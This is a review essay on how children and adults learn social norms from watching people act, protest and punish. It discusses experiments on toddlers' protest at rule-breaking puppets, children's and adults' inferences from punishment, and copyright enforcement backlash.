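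Even the improvised action drew some protest, and Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) studied such actions further in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. Each experiment had 48 three-year-olds. In the first, an adult rummaged in her bag, laughed at what she found and used one object to push or pull another, as if the idea had just occurred to her. In the second, the objects were rubbish (bits of bark, crumpled paper and a damaged snail shell) that an adult had found on the child's chair and put in a bin bag. The adult who later took them out clearly had not planned to use them. For comparison, some children saw her make the same movement by accident and say "Oops!"

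| What the adult did before Max's turn | Experiment | Tasks with protest (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted as if she or he knew the objects | Schmidt and colleagues (2011) | 2.47 |
| Made the action up on the spot | Schmidt and colleagues (2011) | 1.13 |
| Improvised with objects from a bag, addressing the child | Schmidt and colleagues (2016) | 1.56 |
| Improvised with objects from a bag, ignoring the child | Schmidt and colleagues (2016) | 1.13 |
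| Moved objects from a bag by accident | Schmidt and colleagues (2016) | 0.38 |
| Improvised with rubbish, addressing the child | Schmidt and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 |
| Improvised with rubbish, ignoring the child | Schmidt and colleagues (2016) | 0.81 |
| Moved rubbish by accident | Schmidt and colleagues (2016) | 0.19 |

Schmidt and colleagues (2016) call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" who see one person do something once and conclude that it ought to be done that way. The comparison with accidents is convincing. But children protested at the misuse of rubbish in fewer than one task in four, so the tendency isn't overwhelming, though shyness may hide some of it. In the 2008 experiments, children who readily helped Max with simple practical mistakes during the warm-up also protested more in the games (a correlation of 0.46), so the protest counts partly measure how willing a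 child is to interrupt a puppet.

### What a protest adds to a demonstration

At two, then, watching an adult protest adds a great deal, but only against the act that drew the objection.

Three-year-olds depend much less than two-year-olds on seeing a sanction before they protest. In the 2011 experiment, a confident manner alone more than doubled protest, without anyone objecting to anything. Hardecker and Tomasello still found that enforcement raised protest at this age. This may be because a demonstration leaves open whether other ways of doing the thing are also fine, and an objection rules out at least one of them. The adult's example may also have made the children less shy. That explanation failed for the two-year-olds, but it fits the three-year-olds' results because they did protest at the new action.

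Three-year-olds who have seen one correct way of playing often protest at any departure from it, so their protest at a new action is not enough to show that they generalised from the adult's sanction. To show that, researchers would need to find that children protest more at the new action after seeing the rule enforced than after seeing only a demonstration.

A cleaner experiment would start from the control condition in Rakoczy and colleagues' 2008 study, where an adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good and children rarely objected to tipping. A second adult would then come in and protest at the tipping. If the children protested afterwards, they would have to be responding to her reaction, because the demonstrations would have given them no reason to prefer one action. For half of the children, she could protest at the pushing instead.

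### A group's reaction against a group's behaviour

In daily life, a child who sees somebody scolded for something has usually also seen that most other people don't do it. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, tried to separate what children learn from seeing what most people do (the descriptive norm) from what they learn from seeing others approve or disapprove (the injunctive norm). They showed 44 children, all close to their third birthday, videos of five adults taking turns to get a toy out of a puzzle box. The first four used a method that took 3.6 times as long on average as the fifth adult's and included steps that did nothing, so the children had a practical reason to prefer the fifth adult's method.

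What varied was how the four reacted to the fifth.

- In the negative condition they frowned and shook their heads, and one stepped forward to say "No, that's not how you do it!"
- In the positive condition they smiled and nodded, and one gave a thumbs-up and said "Yes, that's a great way to do it!"
- In the neutral condition they did not react.
- A fourth condition was also neutral, but children saw each method three times. In the other conditions, they saw the group's method four times and the lone adult's twice.

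Each child then tried three boxes. The researchers counted how often the child's first attempt used the group's method.

| Reaction to the lone adult | First attempts with the group's method (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| Positive | 2.91 |
| Negative | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.45 |
| Neutral, equal number of demonstrations | 2.18 |

Children used the group's method most in the positive condition, where they should have used it least if approval had made the lone adult's method more attractive. The only reliable difference was between the positive condition and the one with equal demonstrations. Across all conditions, children tried the group's method at some point on an average of 2.75 boxes and the lone adult's quicker method on 0.55. Turner and colleagues conclude that children of this age copy what most people do and pay little attention to what those people think of the alternative.

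The title overstates the result, because the experiment never put the two kinds of norm in real conflict. In the negative condition, the group's behaviour and its reaction both favoured the same method. Children who saw no reaction already chose that method on about two and a half boxes out of three, which left almost no room for disapproval to raise that number. In the positive condition the conflict was mild, because people can praise another method without telling anyone to stop using their own. A genuine conflict would have required the four adults to condemn the method they used themselves, which Turner and colleagues considered but thought too unlike ordinary life. There were also only 11 children in each group.

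Copying and protest measure different things. A child may use the group's method because four adults did, and separately come to think that the other method is wrong. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a reaction could change how children feel about an action without changing what they copy. If a puppet had then opened a box the fifth adult's way, the children who had heard "that's not how you do it" might well have protested. The results are therefore compatible with Hardecker and Tomasello's finding that enforcement increases protest. They suggest that a scolding has little effect on which method three-year-olds use when they have already watched four adults use the same one.

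### Whom the rule covers

A child who has learned a norm also needs some idea of whom it applies to. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested this with 64 children aged about three and a half. The experimenter, the child and a puppet named Max put on matching bracelets and became "Daxos". Another puppet, Henri, wore a black bracelet, spoke with a French accent and said he was a "Fendi" from far away. The experimenter demonstrated an action in a game, saying "We do it like this!" Then one of the puppets either played the game differently or destroyed something the experimenter had made, for instance by bursting a balloon with a flower drawn on it.

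When the puppet played the game wrongly, children protested in an average of 1.81 of 4 tasks if it was Max and 0.56 if it was Henri. When the puppet destroyed something, they protested about equally often for both (1.81 and 1.75). Earlier in the session they had also corrected both puppets equally often for practical mistakes, such as pushing on a music box instead of turning its handle, so they were not simply wary of a foreigner.

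This looks much like the adult distinction between conventional and moral norms. Three-year-olds seem to expect members of their own group to follow its game rules, and everybody to follow a rule against destroying other people's things. Their protests don't seem to come from disliking the rule-breaker. When the experimenter later asked which puppet should have a toy dolphin, 14 of the 16 children who had watched Max break game rules chose Max, compared with 7 of the 16 who had watched him destroy things.

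Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) also found that children protest even when they are not the injured party. In two studies with 224 children, three- and five-year-olds watched game violations and moral transgressions that disadvantaged either themselves or an absent person, and they protested at both kinds.

This experiment has two limits as evidence about sanctions. First, the experimenter said "*We* do it like this!" after emphasizing who "we" were, so she had more or less told the children how far the rule extended. A child who merely sees an adult snap at someone has to work out the rule's scope alone, and none of the children in this experiment saw a wrongdoer corrected before the test. Second, the conventional norms were all rules of invented games. Rakoczy and colleagues caution that games may be special because they stand apart from the rest of social life in a way that property,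 for instance, does not. A child who says that tipping the board isn't daxing may only mean that Max is playing some other game.

### Heyes's objection

Jensen and colleagues think that a child who enforces an arbitrary rule when she has nothing at stake cares about her group's ways of doing things for their own sake. Heyes thinks a much simpler process could produce the same behaviour.

1. The child has watched the adult's action a few seconds or minutes earlier. It is now familiar, and people and other animals tend to like what is familiar.
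2. The puppet does something else. The child's prediction was wrong, and being wrong in this way is unpleasant.
3. Adults have often smiled at the child for copying them, so she associates a repeat of the action with approval. The puppet's version threatens to deprive her of that.
4. She has discovered that certain words make people stop or change what they are doing. Heyes calls "No!", "Stop!" and "must" "pushy words". The child uses them to get the familiar action back.

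None of these steps requires the child to think about what anyone ought to do. Heyes also uses the finding about improvised actions to argue against the researchers who reported it. The children had seen one person do something once, and nobody had approved of it. She argues that inferring a norm from that would have been a mistake, and that a learned dislike of surprises is the more likely explanation.

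Her account fits Hardecker and Tomasello's two-year-olds very well. They had just watched an adult use pushy words about a particular act, and they used those words only about that act.

#### The reply from context

Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) emphasise that children who protest at a mistake in a game do not protest at the same action when it isn't a mistake. They report similar behaviour in pretend play. Once two people have agreed that a stone is soap, two- and three-year-olds expect others who join the game to treat it as soap.

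The block-building experiment contradicts the simplest form of Heyes's account. Building was the most familiar thing anyone could do with the blocks, and the children had been doing it a few minutes before. They still objected when Max said he would dax and then built instead. A liking for familiar actions would, if anything, predict the opposite.

Surprise is a better explanation than familiarity, since a puppet that says it will dax and then builds is surprising. The 2011 experiment is harder for Heyes to explain because Max announced nothing. His action was equally new in every condition, and the children had seen the adult's action equally recently, yet they protested twice as often when the adult had looked confident. Heyes suggests that children have mostly been rewarded for copying adults who act "without hesitation", as the confident adult did. Likewise, few parents reward a child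 for copying an accident.

To explain the results with Henri, she would need to say that children expect less conformity from a stranger, and so are less surprised when he does something odd. That is also possible, but her account then depends on a different piece of past learning for each experiment, and nobody has measured any of them. The claim that three-year-olds have learned a rule that applies in a particular context and to members of a particular group needs less adjustment to explain the same results.

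Three-year-olds are not always so discriminating, which weakens the reply. In Köymen's experiments, pairs of children did sorting tasks in which both had the same instructions, or one had to sort by colour and the other by shape. Three-year-olds were less selective than older children about the contexts in which they enforced a norm. They may respect context when a puppet states it explicitly, but lose track of it in an argument with another child.

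#### The reply from language

Three-year-olds also say things that don't sound like attempts to change anyone's behaviour, such as "It does not go like this", which describes the game and gives no order. In the 2012 experiment, 9 of the 16 children who saw Max play the game wrong criticised him in such terms or told the experimenter that he was doing it wrong. Only 3 of 16 did so for Henri. If children said these things only to get the familiar action back, they should have said them just as often when Henri played.

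However, the experimenter had introduced each action with "We do it like this!", so a child who says "That is not how it is done!" may be echoing her. Children also use such language much less in some other settings. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, where the wrongdoer was an adult, only 5 of 46 children explicitly judged the misdeed, all of them in the older group, aged five or six.

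What two-year-olds say is not evidence against Heyes. In a later review, Schmidt and colleagues note that children under three mostly give orders, and take this as a sign that these children don't yet understand norms as impersonal.

Heyes finds some support in a brain-recording study. Preschoolers who protested when an adult tore a page out of a library book differed from those who kept quiet in their early electrical brain response to pictures of people being harmed. Researchers associate this response with perceptual sensitivity and attention. The evidence is thin, because a child who understands that harming people is wrong would presumably also be quick to notice it.

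#### Tests that could decide

Heyes proposes experiments in which the two accounts make different predictions. In one, the experimenter would make the "right" and "wrong" actions equally familiar before the test. If children protest because the "wrong" action surprises them, they should then protest less. If they have learned a norm, how often they have seen people break it should make little difference.

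In another proposed test, the experimenter would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. On Heyes's account, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult. She expects the rewards to have little effect on children who understand norms, but it is not clear why. By rewarding the opposite action, the experimenter also shows children what people in this room approve of, so a child who understands norms well might conclude that the rule here is to do the opposite. The test would be fairer if the rewards came from a machine, with no person present to show approval.

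In a third proposal, about copying, Heyes predicts that children would easily learn, through rewards, to copy other children, members of another group or people who seem careless. If children are instead born with a special drive to act like their own group, this training should be difficult or fail.

An experimenter could easily combine the familiarity test with a sanction. Children could watch several people push the block and several people tip the board, with nobody commenting, until both actions were familiar. One adult would then object once to the tipping. If the children later protested when Max tipped the board, unfamiliarity could not be the reason. They might still be copying the adult's objection, so the experimenter would also need a third, equally familiar action that broke the same rule in a different way.

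## What children conclude from punishment and copy from punishers

From about the age of four, children can answer questions about an act and punish others. Researchers have interviewed them to learn what they infer about an act from whether people punish it, and have used dolls and games to see how closely children copy an adult who punishes.

### A world where nobody punishes theft

Bregant, Shaw and Kinzler (2016), in *Intuitive Jurisprudence*, questioned 80 children, 20 at each age from five to eight, about an imaginary world in which people punish thieves and another in which thieves are "never punished". The researchers described both worlds in words, which avoids a problem with the protest experiments, where children could copy an angry adult they saw.

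Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, reports that the children "overwhelmingly" said stealing was not bad in the world without punishment, even though they had presumably all heard from parents and teachers that stealing is bad.

What they meant by "bad" is less clear. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, in *Crime Because Punishment?*, suggest that the children may have been thinking of a breach of custom, like eating with one's hands at dinner, or may have meant that theft in that world is not immoral. They could also have been reporting what the inhabitants think. A British child who says that driving on the right isn't bad in France still thinks people should drive on the left in Britain. And if a five-year-old uses "bad" for whatever gets people into trouble, her answer that stealing in that world isn't bad means only that it doesn't get people into trouble there.

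The children's choice of which world to live in helps a little in interpreting what they said about theft. Five- and six-year-olds reliably preferred the world without punishment, and eight-year-olds overwhelmingly preferred the world with it. Children who chose punishment tended to imagine themselves as victims ("So if someone steals from me, they get punished"), while the others more often imagined getting away with something. The eight-year-olds evidently still minded being robbed, so unless they were also the few who called unpunished theft bad, they can't have meant that theft did no harm in the world without punishment.

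Children also liked the victim of a theft more if somebody had punished the thief. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw connect this finding with expressive retributivism, the theory that offenders treat their victims as worth less than themselves and that people who punish them reject that claim. If children reason like this, a child who sees a bully go unpunished may come to think less of the victim, whatever she concludes about bullying.

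### Why other interviews seem to find the opposite

In interview studies on moral and conventional norms, children say that some acts are wrong whatever the rules are. For example, they judge hitting an innocent victim to be wrong even where no rule or adult forbids it (Jambon and Smetana, 2017). *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* (Kenward and Östh, 2012) cites studies, including Judith Smetana's 1985 work, in which children called hitting wrong even when an adult in the story had condoned it.

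According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, psychologists and philosophers still debate whether moral and conventional norms are distinct. Whether or not they are, if children think hitting is wrong even without a rule against it, it is puzzling that they don't think stealing is bad when it goes unpunished.

Part of the answer may be what the interviewer removes from the scenario. If a school has no rule about hitting, a child can still assume that the victim, the parents and the other pupils would object. But a world where thieves are never punished sounds like one where nobody, not even the victims, does anything about theft. That is much stronger evidence about what people there accept than a missing school rule is.

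The acts also differ, because a punch hurts whatever the local rules are, while taking something wrongs its owner only if people recognise that it was hers. A child might reasonably imagine that people who never punish stealing don't much mind who has what. The wording could matter too, since asking whether hitting would *still* be wrong invites the child's own judgment, while asking whether stealing is bad *there* sounds like a question about local opinion.

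In a later study, Bregant told 86 children aged three to eleven about Triangle World, whose triangular inhabitants always get punished for punching one another but never for kicking, or the other way round. She asked the children which of the two happens more often, but not which is worse. Their answers to the second question would have shown whether they think a lack of punishment can excuse an act that plainly hurts.

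Another approach is to ask children about acts they have never heard of, so that they must judge each act by what the interviewer tells them. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Transgressions* (1985), Smetana gave acts nonsense names and varied their moral and conventional attributes.

The same method could isolate the effect of a sanction. An interviewer could tell some children that "mibbing" makes people cry and others that it makes teachers cross. Crying is evidence that the act does harm, whereas a teacher's annoyance is evidence that the teacher disapproves, for whatever reason. Bregant has used invented acts this way with adults, who tended to take punishment as a sign of harm.

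### Whether punished acts seem rare or common

A scolding might also affect how common an observer thinks the forbidden act is. Adults usually expect punishment to deter people, so they would expect a punished act to be rarer. But an observer could also reason that people only bother to punish common acts.

Bregant's two follow-up studies suggest that children come to think of deterrence gradually. One was the Triangle World study. In the other, 77 children aged four to eleven heard about two worlds, one where those who "do bad things" are always punished and one where they never are.

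| Answer | Youngest children | Oldest children (10–11) |
|---|---|---|
| More bad things happen in the world without punishment | 46% (ages 4–5) | 78% |
| "I would rather live in the world without punishment" | 96% (ages 4–5) | 22% |
| The act that nobody punishes happens more | 45% (ages 3–5) | 84% |

Young children might count punishment itself as a "bad thing", which would make the world with punishment worse almost by definition. Partly to avoid this problem, Bregant asked about punching and kicking in the second study, and the answers hardly changed.

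She offers two explanations for the youngest children's answers. They may find the question too hard, since it requires them to think about other people's motives and how those affect behaviour. Or they may reason backwards from punishment to the need for it, and assume that people always punish punching because punching is common. The second explanation has little support as a general account, because the youngest children were close to guessing, at 45% and 46%. At most, some of them were reasoning backwards while others did the opposite.

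Children's views on deterrence also show whether they expect other people to learn from seeing someone punished. In their 2016 study, Bregant and colleagues found that children expected punishment to stop the thief from stealing again, but found no sign that children expected it to influence bystanders. Bregant is cautious about the bystander result because the children were reluctant to predict that anyone who wasn't already a thief would steal, even when the thief went unpunished. This left little room for them to predict that punishment would reduce stealing by bystanders.

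Slightly older children do expect possible punishment to change what others do, at least when they have something at stake. Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues (2014), in *Third-Party Punishment Increases Cooperation in Children*, had 1,120 children aged seven to eleven play a game in which each child chose whether to cooperate with a partner. In some games, a third child could pay to punish a player. The possibility of punishment more than doubled cooperation, although the third child rarely paid to punish.

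Two expectations explained the increase. Children overestimated how often the third child would punish, so cooperating looked like the safer choice. They also expected, correctly, that their partners would cooperate more, and many were willing to cooperate with someone who would do the same.

These children mostly responded to punishment that they expected but never received, so they had not learned a norm from a sanction. Both of their expectations were about what people would do. Cooperation doubled, and this did not require anyone to change their mind about whether people ought to cooperate.

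### Copying an adult's choice of whom to punish

Children can also learn how to punish by watching someone else do it. Kenward and Östh tested whether four-year-olds copy an adult's choice of whom to punish, even when the adult chooses the wrong person. They used dolls because their regional ethics board in Sweden had rejected two designs in which children would have believed they were punishing real people.

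1. Two experimenters act out a story in which two child dolls play happily until one insults and attacks the other.
2. Two adult dolls have seen everything. One does nothing. The other tells one of the children that there will be no sweets and no television.
3. In half of the stories, the adult doll punishes the attacker. In the other half, it punishes the victim.
4. The experimenters tell the story again and let the child decide what an adult doll does. They say that it could be the same as before or something new.

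Each of the 32 children heard four stories, two of each type. The table gives the average percentage of stories in which children did each thing.

| What the child made the adult doll do | After seeing the attacker punished | After seeing the victim punished |
|---|---|---|
| Punish or tell off the attacker | 34% | 22% |
| Punish or tell off the victim | 0% | 14% |
| Nothing at all | 41% | 48% |

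The adult's example made some difference. Seven of the 32 children punished the victim at least once after seeing an adult do so, and none did after seeing the attacker punished. But more often the children corrected the story. Several kept the adult's words and changed only the target, so that the attacker lost the sweets and the television.

Kenward and Östh conclude that the tendency to punish wrongdoers is stronger at this age than the tendency to copy adults, but their data support this only weakly. After the victim's punishment, the difference between 22% and 14% is about 14 stories against 9, and half of the children never punished or told off anyone. Telling the children that they could do "something new" must also have made copying less likely. A safer conclusion is that one adult's example did not make these children treat the victim and the attacker alike.

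It's also unclear where the children's preference for punishing the attacker came from. Kenward and Östh think that the children at least partly wanted wrongdoers to get what they deserved. If the children had only been following adult authority, the adults in the room should have had more influence. However, a child who has seen many ordinary scoldings may have learned that grown-ups punish the one who hits, and so treat a single odd example as an exception. Some of the children's punishments must have come from outside the laboratory, since nobody there had sent a doll to bed.

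Kenward and Östh also point to evidence that preschoolers consider what people deserve when sharing out good things. Smith and Warneken (2016), in *Children's Reasoning about Distributive and Retributive Justice across Development*, note that preschoolers take merit into account but often prefer to give everyone the same. So four-year-olds can think about what people deserve without always acting on it.

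The children showed no particular wish to be the punisher. When offered a choice between the two adult dolls, they picked the punisher only 37% of the time if it had punished the attacker, and 40% if it had punished the victim. Many seem to have chosen by looks. One child said "because it's red", and after the experimenters made the dolls identical, another chose a doll "because it's fatter", as its clothes had billowed out.

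Unlike a real person, a doll can't retaliate against a child who punishes it. In *Five-year-olds punish antisocial adults* (2015), children could give pleasant or unpleasant items to adults and believed the situation was real. When they thought they were giving anonymously, they usually gave unpleasant items to an adult who had behaved badly. Most of those who expected to hand the items over in person did not. A child who leaves a wrongdoer alone may therefore think the wrongdoer deserves punishment but be too frightened to deliver it. Experiments that measure what children have learned by whether they punish will miss such children, just as experiments that count protests miss shy ones.

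### Paying to punish people who shared equally

Children copy an adult's punishment more readily when the adult punishes someone for dividing rewards fairly than when the adult punishes the victim of an attack. Salali, Juda and Henrich (2015), in *Transmission and Development of Costly Punishment in Children*, tested 245 children aged three to eight in a third-party punishment game. The children saw a model give up something to punish a player for how the player had divided rewards with someone else. Some models punished unequal divisions and others equal ones.

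Children copied the punishment of both unequal and equal divisions. Their punishment of equal divisions is more informative, because a child who already dislikes unfairness might punish an unequal division without seeing anyone else do it. Few children would see an equal division as something to punish, so those who punished it were probably following the example.

The children may have concluded that players in this game ought not to divide rewards equally, or they may have thought that punishing was simply what one did on one's turn. The experimenters could have tested this by letting the children divide rewards themselves afterwards. A child who had come to think equal division was wrong should avoid it when sharing.

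House and colleagues (2020), in *Social Norms and Cultural Diversity in the Development of Third-Party Punishment*, told children about a norm instead of having them watch someone punish. They tested 603 children aged four to fourteen in six societies. Some children heard a norm in favour of punishing selfishness, and others heard one in favour of punishing generosity. Children generally began to punish in middle childhood, and in some societies the stated norm began to influence them at about the same time. Norms about punishing selfishness generally had more influence than those about punishing generosity.

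ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) presents the study by House and colleagues as evidence for a universal human norm psychology. Punishment developed similarly across the six societies, but stated norms influenced it in only some of them, so the evidence for a universal response to norms is weaker than the headline suggests. House and colleagues suggest that children's knowledge of local norms may help explain the differences between societies.

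Children also have their own ideas about whom to punish. In *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts*, a study of five- to ten-year-olds, children punished free riders, who benefit from a group effort without contributing, far more than cooperators. Free riders received an average punishment of about 1.6, whether they had many resources or few. Cooperators received an average of 0.44 if they had many resources and 0.73 if they had few.

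Some of children's ideas about whom to punish are not about wrongdoing. Five- and six-year-olds punished characters with few resources more than those with many (1.47 against 0.90), but the older children did not. Researchers therefore need to know whom a child would have punished anyway before they can tell what the child learned from watching a model punish.

### How far existing beliefs limit the lesson

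The experiments on punishers suggest that a child's existing ideas about harm and fairness limit what she can learn from watching someone be punished. Four-year-olds mostly resisted an adult who punished the victim of an attack. Children in Salali and colleagues' game followed a model who punished equal sharing, but the punished player had not been hit or kicked, and losing a reward in a game is a mild penalty. House and colleagues' results were intermediate, since a norm against generosity influenced children less than one against selfishness.

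The comparison is rough. In one case the child acts through a doll, in another she gives up something of her own, and in the third she hears a norm but sees no punishment. Nobody has varied the harmfulness of the act while keeping everything else the same. Punishing a victim is also stranger than teaching an unfamiliar rule, so children might ignore an adult who does it because they doubt his judgement, rather than because their beliefs about hitting are fixed.

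In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of three- and five-year-olds had to identify and punish a rule-breaker. When the offence was putting a yellow toy in a green box, which injured no one, they justified the punishment mostly by citing the rule. A child who saw someone punished for breaking an arbitrary rule like this, without having heard the rule, would have little but the punishment to infer it from.

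If existing beliefs about wrongdoing strictly limited what children could infer, the five- to eight-year-olds in Bregant's study should have insisted that stealing is bad whether or not anyone punishes it, but they did not. They may have been describing the local custom, or they may hold their views about property less firmly than their views about hitting. But if they meant what they appeared to say, a lack of punishment can outweigh what parents have taught.

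In Salali and colleagues' game, copying increased with age, and only the older children also copied a model who chose not to punish. This is surprising because one would expect older children to have firmer views about fairness and to copy a perverse punisher less. They may have accepted more readily that an unfamiliar game can have its own rules. If so, they could copy the model without changing their beliefs about sharing outside the game.

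## How seeing punishment changes adults' judgements and conduct

Researchers can ask adults what they think of an act, so they don't have to infer it from stares or protests. But they have rarely had adults watch someone receive a sanction. In most studies, participants either read that people punish an act or faced the sanction themselves. Someone who only reads about a fine has no money at stake, so if her opinion of the act changes, she must have inferred something from the fine, whereas someone who might have to pay it could change her behaviour just to save money.

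### Blicking and gomping

In the first of four studies, Bregant and colleagues recruited 270 adults online and asked them to imagine a planet whose inhabitants do two things that nobody does on Earth, "blicking" and "gomping". Each participant read one of three descriptions.

- The first group read that the aliens punish blicking but not gomping.
- The second group read that the aliens generally dislike an alien who blicks another alien, but not one who gomps another alien.
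- The third group read conflicting information. The aliens dislike those who blick but don't punish them, and they punish those who gomp but don't dislike them.

In the first group, 90% chose the punished act as morally worse and 92% chose it as more harmful. Dislike had almost as strong an effect, at 83% and 88%. These results are perhaps unsurprising, since participants had only one fact to go on, but they could also have said that the two acts were about the same.

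The third group is more interesting because one act was punished and the other was disliked. A second study, with 125 adults, used the same three groups and asked about harm and disgust. The table shows which act people chose in the third group.

| Question | Study | Punished act | Disliked act | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is morally worse? | 1 | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| Which is more harmful? | 1 | 65% | 19% | 17% |
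| Which is more harmful? | 2 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Which is more disgusting? | 2 | 15% | 63% | 22% |

People thought the punished act was more harmful than the disliked one, no worse morally, and less disgusting. If they took punishment to be simply a stronger form of dislike, they should have chosen the punished act on every question. Bregant and colleagues conclude that punishment is an especially good cue to harm and dislike an especially good cue to disgust. They suggest that the two cancel out when people judge how wrong an act is overall.

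Neither cue is exclusive. In the second study, 74% of those who read only about punishment called the punished act more disgusting, and 93% called it more harmful. (The article prints 73% for harm, but its other counts and its test statistic fit only 40 people out of 43.)

The explanation for the tie on wrongness is plausible but hasn't been tested much. Only 41 people read the conflicting information in the second study. When the researchers repeated the part of the first study that had produced the tie, people again thought the punished act more harmful, but they were also marginally more likely to call it morally worse, so there may be no tie to explain.

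The wording may also have suggested harm, because an alien who "blicks another alien" is doing something to somebody, and a reader might picture a shove or a bite. That can't explain why participants inferred more harm from punishment than from dislike, since both acts had a recipient. But people might infer less harm from punishment for an act that has no recipient, such as eating the wrong food on a holy day. The traveller at the temple, reasoning as these participants did, might wrongly conclude that stepping on the sill is forbidden because it damages the sill, when the real reason is custom.

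Participants also read that the aliens "generally" punish an act, which summarises many sanctions by many enforcers. Someone who sees one old woman shout at one visitor has much less evidence. The question of which act is "morally worse" is also ambiguous, because it could mean worse by the aliens' standards or by the participant's own. The same ambiguity affects the answers of children who said that stealing isn't bad where nobody punishes it.

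### Acts people already know

The other two studies used real offences. For the third, Bregant and colleagues picked two acts out of 38 because earlier raters had put them near the middle of a harmfulness scale. They told 161 adults that both acts were illegal in most places, but that most places punished only one. The preregistered fourth study used four acts and 404 adults. Participants rated each act from 0 to 100.

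| Act | Study | Harm if punished | Harm if not punished | Wrongness if punished | Wrongness if not punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing firewood from elsewhere into a state park | 3 | 45.5 | 29.3 | – | – |
| Betting on sport outside a licensed venue | 3 | 31.3 | 28.4 | – | – |
| Bringing firewood from elsewhere into a state park | 4 | 42.1 | 32.0 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Carrying a switchblade knife | 4 | 46.6 | 34.9 | 40.7 | 29.2 |
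| Taking a short cut past "no trespassing" signs | 4 | 32.7 | 28.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Taking home things an employer plans to throw away | 4 | 23.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 | 30.4 |

All the differences are in the same direction, but only those for firewood and the switchblade are statistically reliable. Across the four acts in the last study, punishment raised both ratings by about seven points, far less than the near-unanimity about blicking might suggest. All four acts were illegal, so the seven points are the effect of punishment beyond that of a prohibition people already know about.

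The firewood result makes sense because few people know why anyone would ban it (the wood can carry insects that kill trees), and hearing that rangers punish people for it suggests there must be a reason. Most adults already have a view about trespassing, and participants rated its wrongness at 45 whether or not they thought people got punished for it. Bregant and colleagues suggest that familiarity may also explain the weak result for gambling. But familiarity can't be the full explanation, because switchblades are familiar too and their ratings moved by more than eleven points.

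The researchers gave no reason why some places don't punish these acts. In real life there usually is a reason, and it matters. For example, a prosecutor may not pursue a theft because it can't be proved, even though they consider theft harmful. The researchers worry that when police officers go unpunished for killing someone, the public may come to see such killings as less harmful. They acknowledge that the effect would probably be small, because people have firmer views about killing than about acts involving firewood.

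Punishment also changes opinions of the people involved. In experiments by Kenworthey Bilz, which Bregant and colleagues cite, punishing a crime lowered the offender's social standing and raised the victim's. An adult who hears about a punishment may therefore revise her view of the act, the offender and the victim, and an experimenter who asks about only one of these will miss any changes in the others.

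### Severe penalties and distrusted authorities

If adults use punishment as evidence about an act, a harsher punishment should make them think the act is worse. Mulder, Verboon and de Cremer (2009), in *Sanctions and moral judgments*, tested this in three experiments and found that severe sanctions led people to condemn rule-breaking and rule-breakers more strongly than mild sanctions did. In a game where players could cooperate or act in their own interest, people disapproved of uncooperative choices more when the fine for them was moderately large than when it was small.

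Another of the experiments concerned cheating in exams. Some students read that cheats would get only a minor rebuke. Others read that cheats would have to leave the exam and, if they cheated again, their degree course. The researchers also measured how much each student trusted the university.

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) set out a model in which observers judge the act and the punisher together. They note that students who trusted their university disapproved of cheating more when the penalty was severe, but that severity made no such difference among students who did not trust it. Trust would matter because a student who thinks her university sets penalties to fit offences can infer from the penalty how serious cheating is, while one who thinks it cares mainly about its reputation learns only that cheating embarrasses it.

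The students only read about the sanction, so their disapproval was not a reaction to being punished themselves. But the researchers measured the students' trust in their university rather than manipulating it, and students who distrust their university could differ from the others in many ways, including how often they have cheated.

In Verboon and van Dijke's *When do severe sanctions enhance compliance?*, students read about a mild penalty for plagiarism or a severe one, expulsion, under rules that applied to everyone or only to some students. The severe penalty made them more willing to comply only when the rules applied to everyone. Fear alone is a poor explanation, because expulsion is just as unpleasant under unfair rules, though students might have hoped to be exempt. Verboon and van Dijke also ran a field survey with similar results, and they attribute the effect to people's moral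 opinion of the authority.

The experiments don't show that disapproval keeps rising as penalties become more extreme, because none of these penalties was outlandish. Expulsion for repeated cheating is severe, but students would recognise it as something a university might reasonably do.

### People who already break the rule

In the early 2000s the record industry began suing individuals who shared music files, and its representatives often said the lawsuits educated the public about copyright. In *Norms and Enforcement*, Depoorter and Vanneste (2005) collected data on whether enforcement has this effect.

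Radkani and Saxe report that, in a study by Depoorter and Vanneste, young adults who had never shared music judged file sharing more unethical the more severe the sanctions they learned about. Those who had shared music judged it less unethical as the proposed sanctions grew. The first result is less secure than the second, because a database summary of the study contains only the weaker claim that severe sanctions did not backfire among people with no experience of file sharing.

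The backlash among file sharers has at least two possible explanations. People who have shared hundreds of songs without seeing anyone suffer are confident that it does little harm. When they hear of a ruinous penalty, they can keep that belief and conclude that the record companies are greedy. They may also be defending themselves, since accepting that file sharing deserves a severe penalty would mean accepting that they deserve one. Or people who already resented copyright may have been the ones who took up file sharing, in which case sharing files didn't change their views.

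The follow-up study *Copyright Backlash* (Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste, 2011) surveyed 404 students aged 18 to 24, all of whom had downloaded illegally. Severe sanctions increased resentment of copyright, most of all among the heaviest downloaders. Students in the severe condition also planned to download more in future than those in the moderate condition.

The same article reports that strict sanctions had a modest deterrent effect. The two findings are compatible if people download less while they fear a lawsuit and make up for it when the danger passes, as Depoorter and Vanneste had proposed. However, students angry about a penalty may describe plans in a survey and never carry them out. A record of their downloads before and after a lawsuit would be much better evidence.

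Sweden came closer to providing a natural experiment when it began to enforce a stricter copyright law in April 2009. *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* describes how researchers surveyed the strength of social norms three months before the law took effect and repeated the survey six months later. They report a gap between copyright law and what people regard as acceptable. These people were living under the law, unlike students who read about a penalty in a questionnaire, but a before-and-after comparison in one country cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of other events in the same period.

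Learning about the record industry's enforcement campaign also made people who had never shared files more convinced that others were downloading.

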